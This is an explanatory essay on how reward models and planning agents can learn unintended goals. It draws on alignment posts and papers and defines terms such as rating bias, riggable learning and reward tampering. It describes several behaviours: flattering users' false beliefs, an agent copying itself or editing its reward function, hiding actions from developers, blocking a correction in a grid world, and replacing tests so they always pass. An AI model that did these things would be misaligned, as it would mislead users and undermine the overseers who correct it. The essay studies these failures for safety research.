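In most of the experiments on language models, a larger reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers treated its scores as correct. But human raters make mistakes, and an agent that can predict people's reactions can also predict their mistakes. A pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, Towards_Keeperhood (2026), in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, uses a thought experiment to work out what a planning chatbot might learn from such raters.

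The imagined chatbot has an *actor* that proposes replies, a transition model that predicts how the user will respond, and a *critic* that scores each proposal. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the reply. Otherwise the actor looks for a better one. People then judge whether the reply seems helpful, harmless and honest, and the critic learns to predict their ratings. A critic normally estimates value, but here it serves as a reward model because a rating immediately follows each reply. The critic also has access to the transition model's internal calculations, which may encode whether a reply is correct and what the user will think of it.

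### Why agreement predicts ratings better than truth

Early in training, the critic may learn a crude rule, such as giving a high score whenever the transition model predicts that the user will answer "great" or "amazing". More ratings let it learn subtler patterns. Training favours patterns that predict ratings well and are simple for a neural network to learn.

Honesty is one such pattern. Users often object to errors, so the transition model probably already detects when a reply conflicts with its own information about the world, and the critic could learn to score those replies lower. But this pattern mispredicts the rating whenever a rater approves a falsehood or marks down an unwelcome truth, and each misprediction weakens it. The critic could instead learn to penalise conflict with the user's beliefs, which the transition model also estimates. That pattern is about as simple, and it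 predicts those ratings correctly.

Suppose users believe the truth about 90% of the questions they ask. Each question has one true and one false answer, and users approve a reply exactly when it matches their belief. A critic that scores truth then correctly predicts 90% of the ratings. The accuracy of a critic that scores agreement depends on how many of the users' mistaken beliefs the transition model can predict. The table assumes that the transition model always has the true answer and never predicts a mistaken belief when the user's belief is true.

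| Mistaken beliefs the transition model anticipates | Ratings predicted by a critic that scores truth | Ratings predicted by a critic that scores agreement | False answers from a chatbot that plans for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Half | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| All | 90% | 100% | 10% |

A better transition model makes this chatbot less truthful. The chatbot predicts users' reactions more accurately, so users approve of more of its replies, but more of those replies are false.

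Towards_Keeperhood offers the argument as a rough analysis and expects a real critic to learn something messier. The claim that the two patterns are about equally simple is a guess. Towards_Keeperhood also warns against relying on intuitions from human honesty, because people may have a deterrent to lying that the critic in the thought experiment lacks. On one theory of the brain, just imagining other people's disapproval feels bad, which discourages people from lying even when no one would find out.

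Better-informed raters would reduce the problem. If fact-checking raised the share of true beliefs to 99%, at most 1% of the answers produced by planning for agreement would be false. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose using trained agents to help people evaluate the next agent. If an agent writes a novel, for example, others could summarise the plot and check the grammar for the person who rates it. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate. Towards_Keeperhood doubts that such help would be enough, because a more capable chatbot could learn in detail what makes a particular person approve.

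The post also suggests keeping information about ratings and raters out of the transition model. That would be hard in this design, because the transition model has to predict the user. Another option it suggests is to stop training the critic after it has learned good values but before it learns to predict the ratings themselves. The developers would have to recognise that moment, and a critic with less training may make more mistakes in unfamiliar cases.

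### Biased ratings and wrong predictions

The chatbot's critic predicts biased ratings correctly. A reward model can also predict good ratings incorrectly. If $r$ is the true reward of a reply, $y$ the rating people would give it and $\hat r$ the reward model's score, then

$$\hat r - r = (\hat r - y) + (y - r)$$

The term $\hat r - y$ is the *prediction error* and $y - r$ is the *rating bias*. Suppose a false reply has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it at 1 and the planner therefore chooses it. If users believe the falsehood and rate it 1, the reward model has predicted their rating accurately, and the whole error is rating bias. If users would rate it 0, but the reward model scores it at 1 because its training data included nothing similar, the whole error is prediction error.

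The usual test of a reward model compares its scores with ratings not used in training. This test can't detect rating bias, and it detects prediction error only for replies like those in the test. Developers can reduce prediction error by collecting more ratings of unfamiliar replies, but they need better judgements to reduce rating bias.

### When a correct rating comes too late

A reward model's prediction errors can be dangerous even if every rating it learns from is correct. Suppose correct ratings take hours of an expert's time, so the reward model has to predict most of them, and the developers keep collecting ratings and retraining it while the agent learns. Even under these favourable conditions, a planner can choose an untried course of action because the reward model gives it a high score that no one has checked.

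A reward model can give extreme scores to unfamiliar inputs. Leike and colleagues note that modern neural networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so an estimated reward can grow without limit. If a reward model has learned from answers of up to 500 words that every extra 100 words adds 0.1, it may give an answer of 100,000 words a bonus of 100. An agent that could read the reward model's parameters could calculate which input scores highest. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, searching for the image that a network scores as most dog-like. The resulting image looks more like a dog than random noise does, but it is not a picture of a dog.

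New ratings can correct such a score only after someone notices it. Suppose the two-state example also has a state C, which the agent can reach from B in one step. C's true reward is −1, but no one has rated it and the reward model scores it at 2. Staying in C forever has a predicted value of 20, so the planner sends the agent there. When the agent arrives, a rater correctly scores C at −1 and the reward model updates immediately. If C has an exit to A, the agent leaves on the next step, and the detour has lowered B's true value from 7.03 to 6.06. If C has no exit, the agent cannot act on the corrected reward model, and B's true value is −9.

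Steven Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) gives two examples of plans for which a later correction would be too late. The agent might send a copy of itself to another computer, or it might edit its own reward function.

One remedy is to collect ratings before the agent acts, since a planning agent can ask people about outcomes it has only predicted, as Leike and colleagues point out. A single rating of a predicted C would have kept the agent out of it. However, the transition model must show the unfamiliar outcome well enough for people to judge it, and Leike and colleagues warn that generated videos might omit important details or be incomprehensible. They also suggest having one part of the agent write a readable plan and another carry it out, so that a person can approve the plan first. Approval still depends on the person's judgement,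 so the bias that affects ratings could also lead them to approve a bad plan.

More capable reward models might generalise better, but their scores would have to be reliable everywhere the planner can search, not just near the training data. Alternatively, it may be enough for the highest-scoring outcomes to be close to the ones people like best, depending on which details the reward model gets wrong.

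Another approach penalises plans with unfamiliar outcomes. Detecting unfamiliar outcomes is easier than grading them, which a reward model must do. But the planner now searches for bad outcomes that the detector misses, and the penalty also discourages good outcomes that are new, since a cure for a disease may be as unfamiliar as a disaster. With a strong enough penalty, the agent might even try to stop the world from changing. Pessimistic ensembles and KL penalties involve a similar trade-off. Developers could go further and allow only a few approved courses of action, which would be safe but would make the planner of little use.

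### Whether noise limits the planner

In all these cases, the planner searches for high scores, so it in effect searches for the reward model's errors too. A situation that the model scores too highly may be easier to reach than real success.

This suggests a more hopeful argument. If a plan scores well only because it fits noise in the reward model, its actions may serve no consistent goal. The agent would then be unable to pursue a strange goal over many steps, so the quality of the reward model would limit how much the agent could achieve, including how much harm it could do.

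The argument works best when errors at different steps are unrelated. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each to the left or right, whichever scores higher. If independent errors determine every choice, the agent ends up on average about 8 steps from where it started. If the reward model slightly overrates the right every time, the agent ends up 100 steps to the right.

Rating bias resembles the constant preference for the right. A critic that rewards agreement scores the same kind of reply higher in every conversation, which gives the chatbot a coherent goal that differs from the designer's. The planner can exploit this bias without finding an unusual input, because raters have already approved many replies that flatter mistaken users.

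Random errors can also produce a consistent goal once training stops, because the reward model then gives a state the same wrong score each time the agent returns to it. In the earlier example with a hundred worthless states, the planner directs the agent to the state with the highest score and keeps it there. Incoherent behaviour can also be harmful, such as when the agent controls a heavy robot arm.

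In a more careful version of the argument, the reward model also estimates its own uncertainty. Far from its training data, the uncertainty would be so high that the planner would have no basis for preferring one plan to another. This could limit the harm from prediction error if the uncertainty estimates are accurate. It doesn't help with rating bias, because when raters consistently approve answers that match their own mistaken beliefs, the reward model can predict their approval with low uncertainty.

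The reward model might also improve along with the transition model, since both are usually neural networks of the same kind. In the comments on Towards_Keeperhood's post, one reader objects that the environment constrains the two very differently, because a transition model learns from rich observations such as whole images, while a critic learns from single numbers. Another reader replies that those numbers can carry a lot of information over a whole training run if a capable judge supplies them. But a judge with a consistent bias would also pass on that bias.

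### The learned values that guide a plan

In an earlier post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes describes how an agent's goals can differ from its rewards. The agents he describes can't query the true reward function about a hypothetical plan, so they use a learned value function to judge which plan is best. An agent's goal may therefore be something other than obtaining reward.

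Byrnes's 2025 post illustrates this with human behaviour. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would be rewarding, but the plan seems bad to them in advance, so they don't. Some people with alcohol addiction go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. In effect, they change their future rewards to match their present values. Avoiding addiction is usually good, but a programmer who relied on rewards to shape an agent's goals might not want the agent to change those rewards.

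The order of learning also matters. According to the 2021 post, once an agent has one concept that predicts a reward accurately, no error remains to make it value another concept that predicts the same reward. If the chatbot's critic learned to score truth first, only the 10% of ratings that truth predicts wrongly would push it towards agreement. This gives some support for stopping the critic's training early. It also suggests that an agent won't necessarily come to value the reward signal itself, even if it learns that the signal exists.

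Developers normally correct a bad goal by training the agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward function or the environment if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to fail for a sufficiently capable planner with a goal the developers don't share, because it can predict that their intervention could disrupt its plan. The agent could avoid this by hiding what it is doing, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch from home.

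### Planning what to learn

An agent may also be able to influence which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while acting on it, and that plan to score well on the version they will have learned by the end of the run. Byrnes cites the paper as an example of experts writing loosely about agents that plan to maximise future reward. The results apply only to agents designed with this aim, not to every agent that learns from rewards.

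Let a history $h$ record all the actions and observations in a run. The learning process gives each candidate reward function a probability that depends on the history. Averaging the candidates with these probabilities gives an expected reward function $e(h)$. The learning process is *unriggable* if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point in the run onwards. The agent can then learn more about the reward function, but it can't push the average result in a direction it prefers.

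In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to choose and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, because success as a banker is easier. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the banker function by asking the mother. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either one leads to the banker function half the time.

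An agent that can rig its learning may accept a guaranteed loss to do so. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both the banker and doctor functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. But asking the father would have scored 1 more under either function.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and gets a reward if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the two rewards without swapping the colours. Each reward function has a probability of 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still gains from the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is easier than winning.

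Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. The child's choice would meet this condition if the parents always agreed.

In a small grid world built to test these ideas, the agent could collect money, collect a stethoscope, or ask a parent first. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asked, each reward function had a weight of one half. The trained agent collected the money without asking, for a nominal score of 4.9. Its score under the doctor function was −0.1, whereas collecting the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

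A chatbot that learns a user's wishes during a conversation could have a similar opportunity. Suppose it doesn't know whether a user wants a report checked for errors or only polished, and polishing is easier to do well. It could ask "Shall I just tidy up the wording?", which makes the user more likely to choose the easier task.

Developers can make any such process uninfluenceable by basing the reward function on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The paper compares this to telling the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if no one had turned the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but that doesn't change what the person would have written. The approach requires careful definitions in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable.

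### Judging the future by the current reward model

Leike and colleagues recommend another safeguard, which draws on Tom Everitt's doctoral thesis of 2018. The agent should judge all predicted outcomes by its current reward model, even if it expects that model to change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this in detail. If $\theta_t$ stands for the reward model's parameters at time $t$, an agent planning at time $k$ replaces

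$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_t) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_k)$$

This removes an incentive for *reward tampering*, or interfering with the process that computes the reward or trains the reward model. If the current reward model scores the result, the agent gains nothing by later replacing it with one that gives higher rewards.

Such an agent may still resist correction. In a grid world from Everitt and colleagues, the designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function favours rocks. The agent receives the correct reward function if it passes the user, and it can also alter the function by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it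 instead plans as though its later behaviour would stay the same, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

The two-state example shows why. Suppose the agent is in B and its reward model scores A at 1 and B at 1.2. The designer is about to correct B's score to 0. The agent can block the correction or set B's score to 100 without giving up any reward.

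| How the agent judges the future | What it does | Predicted value from B | True value from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward model it will have later | Raises B's score to 100 and stays | 1,000 | 0 |
| By the current reward model, foreseeing its own change of behaviour | Blocks the correction and stays | 12.00 | 0 |
| By the current reward model, ignoring any change of behaviour | Accepts the correction, then always tries | 12.00 | 7.03 |

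The agent that blocks the correction foresees that it would always try after being corrected. Its current reward model assigns that behaviour a value of 10.59, less than 12. The agent that accepts the correction ignores this effect, so blocking offers it no advantage. The guarantee also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate.

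None of this corrects the score of 1.2, so an agent that uses its current reward model stays in B until someone else corrects the score. Leike and colleagues distinguish tampering from *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without interfering with it. Judging the future by the current reward model addresses tampering but not reward gaming.

The chatbot would therefore keep telling users what they already believe. It would have no incentive to corrupt the ratings that train its next critic. But it could have an incentive to change a user's mind, because the user's beliefs are part of the outcome that the current critic scores. If an easy but false answer would get a high score once the user believed it, a planner that looks several replies ahead might first persuade the user that it is true.

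Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that treat ratings as evidence about a fixed true reward. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect, if it trusts the user's information. But the designer has to specify how ratings relate to the true reward. If the designer assumes that raters approve only true answers, the agent will still take the false answers they approve to be true. It may also ignore a valid correction that it considers uninformative, or press the user too hard for information.

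### Language-model agents in late 2026

Unlike the chatbot in the thought experiment, most current language-model agents plan by generating text, usually without a separate planner that searches for actions that a reward model scores highly. Reward models and automatic graders mainly affect these agents during training, except in best-of-*n* sampling.

Towards_Keeperhood makes the same distinction and thinks current models are mostly nice partly because they started by learning from human writing. Byrnes gave a similar explanation in 2025, but expected the influence of human writing to weaken as reinforcement learning contributed more to models' abilities. Byrnes also reported "small-but-increasing amounts of sociopathic behavior" in models with more reinforcement learning.

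Ratings can push language models towards agreeing with users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that kept flattery in check. Automatic graders can cause similar problems, as in the earlier experiment with legal questions. Byrnes mentions a coding task in which an agent can earn a high reward by replacing its program's tests with ones that always pass.

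These cases show that training can favour whatever a rater or grader rewards, but not that a model predicted a rater's mistake and planned to use it. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated replies more likely whether or not the model anticipates the rating. An agent whose parameters stay fixed while people use it can't change its reward model during a conversation, although ratings from the conversation may be used to train its successor.

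Better evidence of foresight would come from an agent that exploited a rater's mistake it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Researchers could also change only the agent's information about the rater and see whether its answer to the same question changed. Even then, the agent might have learned a general habit of adapting to its readers. To distinguish this habit from planning for a rating, researchers would have to examine the agent's reasoning or internal calculations as well as its answers.
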